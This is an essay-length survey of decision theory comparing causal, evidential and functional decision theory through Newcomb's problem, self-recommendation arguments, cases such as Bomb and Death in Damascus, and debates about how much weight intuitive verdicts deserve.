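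A more demanding version is that we should do what has worked in the past. One-boxing has an excellent record in Newcomb's problem. Clifton and DiGiovanni answer that a record is useful only if we have reason to think that whatever produced the past successes is still operating. A two-boxer can say that the predictor's generosity produced them, and that the predictor has already either been generous to her or not, while a one-boxer can say that she and the earlier players are subject to the same predictor. We can't tell from the record who is right, and extending it wouldn't help, because more of the same results would fit both explanations.

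Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that we also need principles we accept for reasons other than performance. They think we can reflect on which principles we find most compelling without first finding a neutral test, as people do in ethics.

People do claim that earnings favour one-boxing, as Soares did, so this part of the essay responds to a view that people hold. Some readers wondered whom the essay was arguing with, which is a fair question about a different claim, since nobody says that avoiding certain losses is enough to determine every choice.

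Another reader defended winning as the right way to show what is wrong with two-boxing. He argued that someone's choice can influence which situations actually arise, and that a table of payoffs leaves this out. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, for example, people who would leave the small prize behind rarely see an empty box. But "influence" can't mean "cause" here, since the predictor acted first. He is using FDT's counterfactuals to explain what winning is, so a two-boxer will reject his explanation as well.

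Elsewhere on LessWrong, someone proposed a tournament in which programs following different theories would compete in a simulated world. This would at least produce numbers that everyone accepts. But the organizer would have to decide how often the programs face each problem, because frequent encounters with the seller would hurt programs that follow CDT, and frequent Yankees games would hurt those that follow EDT. She would also have to decide whether the predictors can read the programs' code. If they can, and she assigns the theories to programs at random, she is measuring Sjölander's score. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* makes the underlying point that Newcomb's problem is so unlike an ordinary choice that we can't rely on our everyday sense of a "better" choice, and have to define the word before we compare theories.

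The betting cases can still count against a theory without a neutral measure, because people who follow the theory can foresee, by their own way of counting money, that it will lose them some. On Monday, the buyer who follows CDT would like to be someone who refuses both boxes on Tuesday. Before Mary hears the announcement, a bet on the Yankees is worth $0.70 to her under EDT and a bet on the Red Sox is worth −$0.70, so she would like to be someone who ignores what she is about to hear.

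## Does it count against a theory that it would have you replace it?

The buyer, who follows CDT, and Mary, who follows EDT, would each do better by their own theory's calculation if they stopped following it. Decision theorists call a theory self-recommending if someone who used it to choose a decision theory would choose that same theory. This test looks like a promising way to choose between theories because it judges each one by its own measure of success and so doesn't require a neutral one.

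### Why a follower of CDT would pay to become a one-boxer

Suppose a chooser follows CDT. On Wednesday, a predictor will study her and either fill box B or leave it empty. On Friday, she will face the two boxes. It is now Monday, and a doctor offers her a pill that will make her a one-boxer for the rest of her life. The predictor will be right 99% of the time whether or not she takes it. She reasons as follows:

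1. If she refuses the pill, she will still follow CDT on Friday and take both boxes. The predictor will probably foresee this, so she can expect $11,000.
2. If she takes the pill, she will take only box B. The predictor will probably foresee this too, so she can expect $990,000.
3. The difference counts under CDT, because taking the pill on Monday would cause it.

She would therefore pay up to $979,000 for the pill. But if the doctor came on Thursday instead, the predictor would already have acted, so the pill couldn't affect what is in box B. It would only make her leave $1,000 behind on Friday, and she would pay up to $1,000 to avoid taking it. Her values and her way of calculating are the same whichever day the doctor comes.

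Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe the same change of mind in the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. Before the copying, a follower of CDT who can rewrite her own decision rule should make herself cooperate, because the copy will inherit the new rule. After the copying, she should leave her rule alone, because nothing she does to herself will affect the copy. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that if she can rewrite herself at time *t*, CDT recommends that from then on she do whatever would have been best according to the causal counterfactuals she could construct at *t*. LessWrong users call this rule "son of CDT".

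Son of CDT differs from FDT when a predictor who models the chooser studied her before the switch. Suppose she switches on Monday:

| When the predictor studied her | CDT | Son of CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Monday | take both boxes | take both boxes | take box B only |
| After Monday | take both boxes | take box B only | take box B only |

Soares and Fallenstein think the top row matters because anyone with an old copy of a decision procedure could exploit it. In their example, a researcher has the original code of a wealthy AI system. He can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the system pays him $100 million, but he will release it only if he is confident that the system will pay. Before he decides, the system can change itself so that it would refuse. If it would make this change, he can work that out from the original code, and he won't release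 the virus.

But a system that follows CDT treats the behaviour the researcher predicts from the old code as fixed. If he already expects it to pay, he will release the virus anyway, and refusing will then cost the system $150 million, while paying would cost $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein note that the system might even pay $49 million to avoid the change, since it expects the change to cost $50 million. Son of CDT doesn't help if the researcher got the code before the switch.

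For people, the difference between son of CDT and FDT is probably small in practice, because hardly anyone's earlier self has been studied closely enough for it to matter. Still, the difference means that an advocate of FDT can say that CDT recommends its own replacement, but not that it recommends FDT.

### Do EDT and FDT recommend themselves?

Soares and Fallenstein say that EDT is unstable in a similar way. Another of their examples also involves an AI system, but it works just as well with a human investor. She thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost her $150 million. A perfect predictor, known for honesty, finds out whether the scandal is coming. He writes a letter asking her for $100 million, and sends it if either there is no scandal and she would pay on receiving the letter, or there is a scandal and she wouldn't. The letter explains all this.

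Once an investor who follows EDT has read the letter, paying is conclusive evidence that there is no scandal, and refusing is conclusive evidence that there is one. She would rather lose $100 million than $150 million, so she pays. Before any letter arrives, however, she can compare the average losses of two kinds of investor:

Would pay: 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million

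Would refuse: 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million

An investor who would pay receives the letter whenever there is no scandal, while one who would refuse receives it only when the scandal is coming anyway. A follower of EDT would therefore spend up to $99.6 million in advance to become someone who refuses.

For a follower of CDT, it is too late to switch theories once the predictor has acted, but a follower of EDT can still switch until she sees the evidence. In the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, she takes both boxes if she sees the million, so before looking she would like to bind herself to leave the $1,000. She would want this even after the predictor has filled box B or left it empty, because binding herself is good evidence that it is full. The theory she would most like to switch to would ignore what she learns after the switch but keep using what she learned before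 it.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that FDT does better by its own standard. In their example, a blackmailer has information that would cost the chooser $1,000,000 if it came out. He can start a program that will publish it unless she pays him $1,000, and he starts it only if he predicts that she will pay. Followers of CDT and EDT pay once the program is running, though they would have paid beforehand for a commitment to refuse. A follower of FDT refuses even after receiving the blackmail letter.

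She would pay if the blackmailer were a bad enough predictor. If he wrongly expects a refuser to pay with probability 0.0009, refusing costs her 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average. That is less than the $1,000 she would pay, so she refuses. If the probability is above 0.001, she pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as an error rate at which she would pay, but they must mean 0.11%.) She has no use for a binding commitment because she already acts as she would have bound herself to act. She also doesn't want to follow CDT just for this decision, because by her counterfactuals the blackmailer would have foreseen that.

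Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT is "so far as we know, reflectively stable in fair problems", and they need the restriction to fair problems. Stephen Casper (2020), in *Dissolving Confusion around Functional Decision Theory*, imagines "mind police" who read people's minds and destroy anyone who follows a particular theory. Followers of whichever theory the police target would do well to switch. A commenter on his post described a being called Alpha, who rewards people for choosing the alphabetically first option, but only if they chose it for that reason. Followers of FDT should want to become alphabetizers before they meet Alpha. The commenter claimed only that theories like FDT recommend themselves when the payoffs depend on what someone is disposed to choose, and not on how she arrives at that choice.

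A bad theory can also recommend itself. Someone who always takes the alphabetically first option will stick with that rule when choosing between "alphabetical choice", CDT, EDT and FDT. Self-recommendation therefore can't show that a theory is correct, though failing to recommend itself might show that a theory is incorrect.

### Two principles in conflict

Two commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum argued about this in 2019. One, who favoured FDT, found it odd to call two-boxing correct if a better-prepared version of the same person would have one-boxed. The other, who was more sympathetic to CDT, replied that CDT may be the right account of which acts are rational even if people would do better to reason in some other way. He said that we need a further premise to conclude that CDT is false, which he called "No Self-Effacement". On this premise, if a theory implies that it is rational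 to commit to a decision procedure, then the acts that the procedure leads to must be rational too.

He was more convinced by "Don't Make Things Worse", the principle that it isn't rational to take a decision that would definitely make things worse. MacAskill defends a similar principle, Guaranteed Payoffs, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Under this principle, someone who is certain what state the world is in and what she would get from each act should choose the act with the highest utility. MacAskill thinks every plausible theory should respect this, because there is no uncertainty left for an expected-utility calculation to handle.

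To see the conflict, suppose that the boxes are transparent and that on Monday, before the prediction, the chooser binds herself to leave the $1,000. All three theories agree that this is rational. On Friday, she sees a million dollars in box B and leaves the $1,000. Her act on Friday is rational according to No Self-Effacement, because the commitment was, but irrational according to Don't Make Things Worse, because she left $1,000 she could have had. Anyone who approves of the commitment has to reject one of the principles.

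A follower of FDT might try to keep both by denying that she made things worse, but this changes what "worse" means. She would say that if she had taken the $1,000, the predictor would have foreseen it and she would probably have seen an empty box. The principle appeals to people because they read the counterfactual in the ordinary way, imagining that the money they can see stays where it is.

The FDT supporter complained that the arguments he had seen for CDT were either circular or rested on a feeling that it is right. When someone asked whether the case for FDT was any less circular, he said that self-consistency was secondary for him. His main argument was that FDT gets people more utility, which supporters of CDT want too. His opponent answered that if we judge a procedure by what adopting it would cause, son of CDT gets the most utility, and that using FDT's standard instead would be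 arguing backwards from the conclusion.

Another comment challenged the intuition behind Don't Make Things Worse. People may also find it obvious that a *rational person* wouldn't take a decision that definitely makes things worse, or that doing so isn't good policy. But CDT can recommend becoming a person who sometimes takes such decisions. If people don't intuitively draw a sharp distinction between acts and policies, their intuition doesn't fully support CDT. The defender of CDT replied that he did intuitively distinguish them, and that he saw nothing very strange in rationally committing oneself to act irrationally later.

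Neither principle begs the question by itself. No Self-Effacement doesn't mention predictors or counterfactuals, and someone could accept it before finding out that CDT violates it. Followers of both CDT and EDT can accept Guaranteed Payoffs, though they disagree about Newcomb's problem, so it isn't just a restatement of CDT. But each principle is unacceptable to the people it is supposed to persuade. The defender of CDT thought the choice between the principles was ultimately a matter of intuition.

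### Bomb

MacAskill's case Bomb raises the stakes of this conflict from $1,000 to a life. The chooser can see the bomb that will burn her to death if she takes Left, and taking Right costs $100. The predictor, who died long ago and had an error rate of one in 10²⁴, put the bomb in Left because a simulation of her took Right. Let *L* be the number of dollars she would give up to avoid burning to death.

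| | Take Left | Take Right |
|---|---|---|
| As a policy, before the prediction | loses L ÷ 10²⁴ on average | loses about $100 |
| As an act, after seeing the bomb | loses L | loses $100 |

If *L* is $10 million, a policy of taking Left costs her 10⁷ ÷ 10²⁴ dollars on average, which is far less than a trillionth of a cent. It remains the better policy unless *L* is more than $10²⁶, or $100 trillion trillion, the figure Casper gives. People run much greater risks of dying for much less than $100 when they drive to a shop, so the policy can make sense even if no sum of money could make up for burning to death. As an act, however, taking Right is better whenever *L* is more than $100. So if *L* is between $100 and $10²⁶, the best policy requires an act that she can see will kill her.

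A follower of CDT who could bind herself before the prediction would bind herself to take Left. But the predictor died long ago, so someone who has adopted son of CDT since then takes Right. At any time before she looks, a follower of EDT would bind herself to take Left. Of the theories considered here, only FDT recommends taking Left to someone who can already see the bomb and never bound herself.

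In his comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski compared MacAskill's objection to a gambler calling a bet irrational after losing it, though the odds were a trillion trillion to one in his favour. He added that followers of FDT and CDT have different ideas of what a decision problem is. If MacAskill had said only that Left is fatal and Right costs $100, FDT would also recommend Right. But MacAskill also described a predictor, so Demski gives the scene with the bomb only the tiny weight that the description implies.

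The comparison with the gambler is incomplete because he has nothing left to decide once he has lost his bet, whereas this chooser can still take Right and live. She is more like a gambler who has lost but could walk away without paying. We would probably think he should pay, but only because he owes someone the money. In MacAskill's example, the predictor is long dead and the chooser is the last person in the universe, so there is nobody she could owe anything.

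Another commenter noticed that MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated chooser saw. If she saw an empty box, she took Left, so the predictor made a mistake by putting a bomb there. In that version, he argued, even updateless decision theory recommends Right. If she saw a bomb, the chooser can't tell whether she is the simulation or the real person. Suppose she cares only about herself. Her choice makes no difference to her if she is the simulation, and Left will kill her if she is real, so it seems she should take Right. Someone replied that even this selfish person would want to bind herself to Left before she opened her eyes. The commenter agreed, but thought she could answer that she hadn't done so. The other person conceded that it would then be "rational" for her to take Right, though he kept the word in quotation marks.

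### Can a theory be true if it tells people not to follow it?

Derek Parfit had already defended theories of this kind in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In an example he took from Thomas Schelling, an armed robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a while. He tells the robber that he loves his children and that the robber should go ahead and kill them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. Parfit argued that it was rational for the man to take the drug, even though what he does after taking it is irrational.

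Parfit called a theory self-effacing if it tells people to believe some other theory, and he denied that this shows it to be false. He illustrated this by imagining that Satan rules the universe. Satan can't change which theory of rationality is best, but he can make sure that believing it has bad effects. The best theory would then tell people to stop believing it. Casper's example of the mind police supports much the same point, since they can make any theory self-effacing by punishing its followers.

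On this view, a two-boxer can consistently say that taking the pill on Monday was a good idea and that leaving the $1,000 behind on Friday is still irrational. She can even admit that praising CDT is unwise if it makes people less likely to become one-boxers, because a theory can be true even if promoting it is unwise. MacAskill likewise thinks that we can use CDT to judge what kind of person to be separately from how to act.

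A supporter of FDT can answer that Satan punishes people for what they believe, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to what it expects them to do. So she can weaken No Self-Effacement to require only that the correct theory recommend itself in fair problems. Parfit's example doesn't refute this version, but a two-boxer can object that they disagree about which problems are fair. Schelling's robber is also harder to dismiss than Satan because, like the predictor, he responds only to what he expects the man to do. Someone who thinks the drugged man's behaviour is irrational has reason to think the same of one-boxing after the pill.

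### Choosing a theory from outside the world

Casper tries to use CDT to argue for FDT. He agrees with two-boxers that a follower of CDT, once she faces the boxes, can do no better than take both. He thinks her mistake was to follow CDT at all. For him, decision theory is about "what type of source code you should be running", where a person's source code is whatever determines how she chooses. He describes FDT as the result of using CDT to select the code with which someone will enter Newcomb's problem. That code is a cause of both the prediction and her act.

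This gives Casper a way to decide which correlations matter. If the predictor goes only by eye colour, as MacAskill's goes only by nationality, choosing different code wouldn't change the prediction, so the best code takes both boxes. But if the predictor infers what someone's code is probably like from her behaviour in similar problems, the best code takes one box, even if nobody has modelled her reasoning. Casper thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of subjunctive dependence leaves this case out. One commenter disagreed, arguing that the person's earlier behaviour depended on the same decision procedure.

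A follower of CDT who selects her code partway through her life will select son of CDT, because some predictions about her may already exist. Casper's argument therefore gives her a reason in her own terms to prefer FDT only if she chooses before any predictor has studied her. In *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals*, Leong describes Casper's argument as imagining someone outside the universe who uses CDT to decide what code a person inside it should have. This outsider resembles Sjölander's policy-maker, and a two-boxer can again reply that the person facing the boxes isn't in that position.

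Even when judged from outside, the best code depends on what the world is like. In Parfit's example, a driver will rescue a hitchhiker dying in a desert only if he can tell that she will pay him once they reach town. A follower of CDT wouldn't pay once she was safe, so the driver leaves her there, but he rescues a follower of FDT. One of Casper's readers added a second kind of driver, who strands people on purpose and demands a tenth of their income every year. He has no reason to strand followers of CDT, but he can exploit followers of FDT who can't tell him from an honest rescuer. If there are enough drivers like him, CDT may be the better code. Casper accepted that such questions are hard, but he thought they were about how likely each situation is and did not threaten his framework.

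Leong raised a more basic objection. If CDT recommends replacing CDT, why should we trust its recommendation? Casper answered that he didn't especially care, and that because of the mind police, no theory worth having always recommends itself. Leong had offered his own answer along with the objection, based on reflective equilibrium, in which we adjust our views until they are consistent with one another. If we start with CDT, which doesn't recommend itself, this process may lead us to FDT, which does. He admitted that relying on a theory we end up rejecting isn't ideal, but said that we have to reason from some starting point.

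We can reasonably give up a view because of what follows from it, as mathematicians do when they derive a contradiction from an assumption. But CDT doesn't lead to a contradiction here. It implies that FDT would be the best code to install before any predictions are made, and that someone facing the boxes should take both boxes. Parfit's examples show that these two claims can both be true. Leong's step from CDT to FDT therefore also needs No Self-Effacement. Someone who finds Guaranteed Payoffs more convincing can consistently keep CDT as her account of rational acts and accept that it isn't always the best theory to follow.

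Leong also considered leaving CDT out of the argument. A chooser outside the universe has no past, so no predictor has studied her and she has seen nothing that her choice could be evidence about. CDT, EDT and FDT should then all select the same code, and the argument would no longer depend on a theory that we go on to reject. But he wasn't satisfied, because we need a reason to care what such a chooser would select when we know she doesn't exist. The best reason he could find was a comparison with robots. We think a robot's program is probably good if it matches what a designer would have installed to prepare the robot for a wide variety of situations. But a robot's designer can choose its program before it meets any predictors. A follower of CDT in front of the two boxes had no designer who made that choice for her, and she can say that she has to choose in her present situation.

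## Can verdicts about particular cases decide between the theories?

Philosophers more often choose between decision theories by looking at cases than by asking whether a theory recommends itself. They describe cases, judge what seems the right thing to do in each, and prefer the theory whose recommendations match those judgments most often. Levinstein and Soares use this method openly in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, where they call the verdicts on their cases "data". They look for cases on which people agree, because intuitions about Newcomb's problem are too divided for it to be decisive.

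### Acts that are evidence against themselves

Andy Egan published one of the best-known cases in 2007. A chooser can press a button that will kill every psychopath. She would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but would much rather live with them than die. She is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Suppose pressing is worth 10 to her if she isn't a psychopath and −100 if she is, and not pressing is worth 0.

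Under CDT, she holds fixed whether she is a psychopath. Let *q* be her probability that she is. Pressing is then worth

10 × (1 − q) − 100 × q = 10 − 110q,

which is more than 0 if *q* is below 1/11, or about 9%. If she thinks she is unlikely to press and puts *q* at 2%, pressing is worth 7.8, so CDT recommends it. Under EDT, she uses the probability that she is a psychopath *given* that she presses. If that is 95%, pressing is worth −94.5, so she leaves the button alone. Egan thought this was clearly right.

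FDT's recommendation depends on what a psychopath is. Levinstein and Soares assume that whether someone is a psychopath depends on how she would act in various circumstances, which her decision procedure determines. If her procedure returned "press", she would be a psychopath and would die, so FDT recommends not pressing. But they mention another model, in which the condition affects what people do in a way that bypasses their reasoning. Her procedure's output would then make no difference to *q*, and FDT would seem to recommend pressing when *q* is 2%.

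Death in Damascus is an older case from Gibbard and Harper. In Levinstein and Soares's version, Death tells a traveller in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. He decided yesterday which city to wait in, and he predicts her perfectly. She can stay or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and she values her life at $1,000.

| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | $0 | $1,000 |
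| Flee | $999 | −$1 |

She will die wherever she goes, so EDT and FDT both recommend staying and saving the dollar. Under CDT, the value of each option depends on *d*, her probability that Death is in Damascus. Staying is worth $1,000 × (1 − *d*) and fleeing is worth $1,000*d* − $1. If she is sure she will stay, *d* is 1 and fleeing looks $999 better. If she is sure she will flee, *d* is 0 and staying looks $1,001 better. CDT therefore seems to recommend whichever option she expects not to take.

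### Stable choices and their cost

Joyce and Arntzenius both repair CDT by having the chooser go on deliberating until her answer stops changing. Suppose the traveller starts out 90% confident that she will stay. Staying is then worth $100 and fleeing $899. But she knows that she follows CDT, so this result is evidence that she will flee, and therefore that Death is in Aleppo. She should adjust *d* and calculate again. She can stop when the two options are equally good:

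1,000 × (1 − d) = 1,000d − 1, so d = 0.5005.

At that point, she learns nothing new from the calculation. Joyce thinks she is then free to go to either city. Arntzenius thinks CDT specifies only how confident she should be that she will stay, not what she should do.

The repair helps with Egan's button. If 95% of people who press are psychopaths, compared with 1% of those who don't, the chooser's deliberation settles when she thinks there is about a 9% chance that she will press, so she probably won't.

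One problem is that the traveller may pay $1 to die in Aleppo when she could have died in Damascus for free. Ahmed described a more serious one. Suppose that fleeing is now free, and that someone offers her, for $1, a coin toss whose result Death can't predict. Without the coin, she is certain to die. With it, she has an even chance of living, which is worth $499 on average after the $1 charge. But under CDT, staying is worth 1,000 × (1 − *d*) and fleeing is worth 1,000*d*, so whatever *d* is, at least one of them is worth $500 or more, and she refuses the coin. Levinstein and Soares find it hard to believe that even a committed defender of CDT would do this.

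They also describe a case that no such repair can handle. The traveller can instead pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus, where anyone who dies gets a conversation with the gods worth $1,501 to her. Dying there leaves her $500 ahead, while surviving leaves her $1 behind. Since Death always finds her, climbing gets her $500 and going to either city gets her nothing. Yet wherever Death is waiting, she would do better in either city than on the mountain, so CDT never recommends the climb, whatever she believes about where Death is waiting. A causalist who wants to recommend it has to give up dominance, as Spencer and Wells did because of their own button case.

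Some philosophers deny that Egan's case gives us a reason to repair CDT. Cantwell (2010), in *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory*, argues that Egan judges CDT by a description of the situation inconsistent with the one CDT uses. The chooser who values pressing at 7.8 thinks she probably isn't a psychopath, while a reader who finds her reckless is picturing someone who has pressed and so probably is one. Cantwell grants that CDT can recommend acts that look wrong as soon as the chooser has decided on them. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, rejects CDT but doesn't think Egan's cases strengthen the argument against it. He argues that if Newcomb's problem doesn't refute CDT, Egan's cases don't either.

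### A bet that is sure to lose

Ahmed's own counterexample, from *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past* (2014), involves a chooser but no predictor. She is sure that the past determines what she does, and she must take one of two bets on P, the proposition that the past was in a state that would cause her to take Bet 2.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
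| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

CDT appears to recommend Bet 1, because Bet 1 is $9 better whatever the past was like and she can't affect the past. But if she takes Bet 1, the past can't have caused her to take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. Ahmed concludes that CDT recommends a bet she is certain to lose over one she is certain to win, and that this refutes CDT. EDT recommends Bet 2. FDT presumably does too, because what the past leads her to do depends on what her procedure returns.

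In *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, Schwarz objects that the wording makes the verdict look more secure than it is. The chooser arguably *can* affect whether P is true, because if she took Bet 1, the past would not be one that causes her to take Bet 2. If that is right, CDT too recommends Bet 2. And if Bob, who offers the bets, settles them by watching which one she takes, her winnings depend on her act and not on the distant past.

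Schwarz prefers a version without bets. The chooser strongly wants the state of the world 10,000 years ago to have been one that, given the laws, leads her to lower her hand, but she also enjoys raising it. This case resembles Newcomb's problem, where the ancient state plays the role of the prediction and the pleasure of raising her hand plays the role of the extra $1,000. Schwarz's intuitions are weak, but they favour raising her hand, the opposite of Ahmed's verdict.

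He does agree with Ahmed about a companion case. The chooser has strong evidence that a deterministic theory S gives the true laws of nature. She affirms S by raising her hand and denies it by lowering her hand, and she wants only to tell the truth. It seems obvious that she should affirm S. But if she follows CDT and holds the distant past fixed, she reasons as follows:

1. Suppose that the past and S together imply that she lowers her hand. If she raised it, S would be false, so she would certainly affirm a falsehood. If she lowered it, she would probably deny a truth, but there is a small chance that S is false and her denial correct.
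2. Suppose that they don't imply this. If she lowered her hand, S would be false and her denial would certainly be correct. If she raised it, she would probably affirm a truth, but she might not.
3. So she is more likely to tell the truth by denying S, either way.

The past and the laws together settle what the agent does. She has no causal control over either, but she can't hold both fixed and still imagine choosing differently, as Schwarz explains in *Decision-making under determinism*. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, blame the standard account of counterfactuals, on which the laws would have been different if she had acted differently. They think causalists can change that account and keep CDT. Schwarz is inclined to say there is no fact about what the agent should do.

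### Keeping score

FDT also gives counterintuitive verdicts. In MacAskill's bomb case, it recommends taking the box with the bomb. Schwarz gives another case in *On Functional Decision Theory*. A woman knows that having children would make her miserable, but she has reason to think that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, she would probably not exist, and she would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT recommends having children, although she already exists and her choice can't change that.

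The table below compares the theories on ten cases. The second column gives the verdict that someone who relied on the case expected readers to share, and ✗ marks where a theory departs from it. In the letter case, an honest predictor sends an investor a letter that gives her news of a scandal but no way to prevent it.

| Case | Expected verdict | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking lesion | smoke | smoke | refrain ✗ (smoke, on the tickle defence) | smoke |
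| Letter about a scandal | don't pay | don't pay | pay ✗ | don't pay |
| Exact twin | cooperate | defect ✗ | cooperate | cooperate |
| Psychopath button | don't press | press ✗ (probably don't, if repaired) | don't press | don't press (on the first model) |
| Death in Damascus | stay | no stable answer, or either city ✗ | stay | stay |
| Death, with a coin for sale | buy it | don't buy ✗ | buy it | buy it |
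| Death on Olympus | climb | don't climb ✗ | climb | climb |
| Betting on the Past | Bet 2 | Bet 1 ✗ | Bet 2 | Bet 2 |
| Bomb | take Right | take Right | take Right | take Left ✗ |
| Following her father | no children | no children | no children | children ✗ |

None of the theories fits every verdict. CDT departs from six of them, and EDT and FDT from two each. But three of CDT's six departures come from cases about Death, and anyone could make more such cases by adding another city. Suppose we count the Death cases as one, leave out the twin and Betting on the Past because causalists dispute those verdicts, and add Mary's bets on the Yankees. CDT and FDT then each depart from two of the seven verdicts, and EDT from three. Nobody has a rule for sampling cases that would settle which count is fair.

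Some combinations of verdicts may be impossible for any theory that scores each act by supposing that the chooser performs it. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga proves that no such theory, whatever kind of supposing it uses, can require the chooser both to affirm the laws she believes in and to take both boxes in problems like Newcomb's. Many causalists want a theory that requires both. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco tries to escape the proof by treating the laws as a kind of predictor and letting the chooser's probabilities shift as she makes up her mind.

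People can also save a theory by filling in the details of a case. In Murder Lesion, a citizen is deciding whether to shoot a despot. A fifth of the population has a lesion that makes people bolder but makes their hands shake. Of people with the lesion, 80% shoot and always miss, which makes life much worse (−30). Of people without it, 10% shoot and always hit, which makes life better (+10). So two thirds of those who shoot have the lesion, and shooting averages about −17. Levinstein and Soares criticize CDT because its followers sometimes shoot and do predictably worse than people who never shoot.

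They then say that the case is underspecified for FDT, and add that the lesion works by sometimes overriding FDT's advice. Among people who do follow the advice, the lesion is no more common than in the whole population, so shooting averages 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = +2, and FDT recommends it. They accept that people who shoot may still do worse on average, but attribute this to factors outside FDT's control. That may be a fair reading of the case, but a follower of CDT who knew the same details could also justify shooting, so the case no longer favours FDT over CDT.

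Yablo (2021), in *World Domination in Decision Theory and Formal Epistemology*, notes that people's intuitions shift when the "same" game is described differently. For example, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who one-boxes, says in *Can you control the past?* that he feels more drawn to two-boxing if the predictor is his long-dead great-grandfather, who was right about 80% of the time and left the boxes in the attic for his eighteenth birthday. With the usual prizes, one-boxing is still worth $800,000 according to EDT, and two-boxing $201,000.

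### Weighing verdicts against principles

Few philosophers think we should simply count verdicts. The standard alternative is reflective equilibrium, a method that Nelson Goodman described for logic and John Rawls for ethics. We start with the verdicts and general principles that seem right to us and look for conflicts. Each verdict has some weight of its own, but any of them can be revised. When we find a conflict, we revise whichever side we are less sure of and check what else has to change. We also consider whether a principle is simple and plausible in itself. We stop when our principles and verdicts agree.

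Suppose someone accepts Causal Dominance but also feels sure that the traveller should climb Olympus. If she is more confident about the climb, she gives up the principle and needs another reason for any two-boxing she still endorses. If she is more confident in the principle, she concludes that the traveller should not climb and tries to explain why climbing seemed so sensible. Either response can lead to an equilibrium, so the method can settle what one person should think, given her starting views, even if it doesn't bring people with different starting views to agree.

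A satirical LessWrong post, *VDT* (2025), takes fit with intuition to its limit by proposing a theory that consists of asking Claude, an AI chatbot, what to do. One commenter thought this raised a serious question about what elaborate decision theories are for if asking Claude fits our intuitions better. The commenter said its only disadvantage is that it is less simple and elegant than the others, and asked how much we care about that. One answer is that we want a theory to explain *why* an act is right, which a list of correct answers doesn't do.

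### DiGiovanni's objection

DiGiovanni (2026), in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, argues that verdicts should have no weight of their own at all. He imagines a clever friend who has spent the weekend playing an unfamiliar dice game at a casino. The rules were too complicated for the friend to work out the odds. It just seemed obvious that he should play, he says, and *that* is why he thinks he was likely to win. DiGiovanni thinks we make the same mistake when we adopt a decision theory because it tells us to do what already seemed obvious. His argument goes roughly like this:

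1. If someone should choose an act, there must be reasons for it, which are considerations about her situation that make the act worth choosing.
2. The verdict "I should choose A" claims only that there are decisive reasons to choose A.
3. So the verdict is not itself one of those reasons and adds nothing to them. If anything justifies choosing A, it is the reasons.
4. So we shouldn't support a theory by pointing out that it gives the verdicts we like. We should use verdicts to discover possible reasons, and then consider how compelling those reasons are in themselves.

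A reason can be about a single case, and it can be vague, as long as it identifies what makes the act worth choosing. So he isn't saying that general principles are more important than particular cases.

He applies this to two verdicts that he shares. He feels strongly that one should smoke in the smoking lesion problem. The reason seems to be that we shouldn't "manage the news", as Lewis put it, by choosing an act just because it would be evidence of something good. He also feels strongly that one should cooperate with an exact twin, and the reason seems to be that the twin is logically guaranteed to do the same. But choosing an act because of what it guarantees about someone it can't affect also sounds like managing the news.

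An advocate of FDT can reply that a chooser *is* her decision algorithm, which is running in both rooms, so she is doing more than gathering good news about the other room. DiGiovanni questions whether he is an algorithm, since he seems to be just a human being. There may be good independent arguments that he is, but he thinks many supporters of FDT accept this picture because it lets them cooperate, citing Levinstein and Soares as an example. He thinks our view of what a chooser is should determine whether she cooperates, not the reverse.

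The verdict and the reason are hard to separate in this example. The fact that the twin will do the same supports cooperating only if such facts count in favour of an act, and followers of CDT deny that they do. To judge whether they count, we would probably picture the twin and notice that cooperating seems right. DiGiovanni can ask us to consider the reason "in itself", but some of its appeal may come from the verdict he wants to set aside.

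### Two replies

Coherentists reply that a verdict and a principle can each make the other more credible, because they think beliefs are justified by how well they support one another, not by resting on a foundation. DiGiovanni answers that different *reasons* may support each other in this way, but that a verdict can't be part of this mutual support, because it is only a claim that reasons exist.

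This answer moves too quickly from a claim's content to what can support it. To say "this theorem has a proof" is also only to claim that something else exists, and only a proof could make it true. But a student can justifiably believe it because her professor told her, and can then reject a conjecture that would make the theorem false. In the same way, a verdict could count against a theory even if it adds nothing to the reasons for the act. The student, however, relies on her professor's knowledge of proofs. A coherentist who defends verdicts this way likewise needs some ground for thinking that they indicate good reasons, so her reply depends on how reliable the verdicts are.

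DiGiovanni also considers the reply that a strong verdict may be evidence of good reasons that we can't yet put into words. He accepts that it could be, and thinks we could show this if we had plenty of feedback on similar questions or had checked how often our earlier guesses were right. We often get quick feedback when a reason is easy to state. For example, someone who feels that she should smoke soon thinks of the point about managing the news. But after years of thinking about a case, the reasons still missing are the ones that are hard to state, and DiGiovanni can't think of many examples of people eventually finding such reasons. He would change his mind if a well-designed study showed that verdicts predict such reasons.

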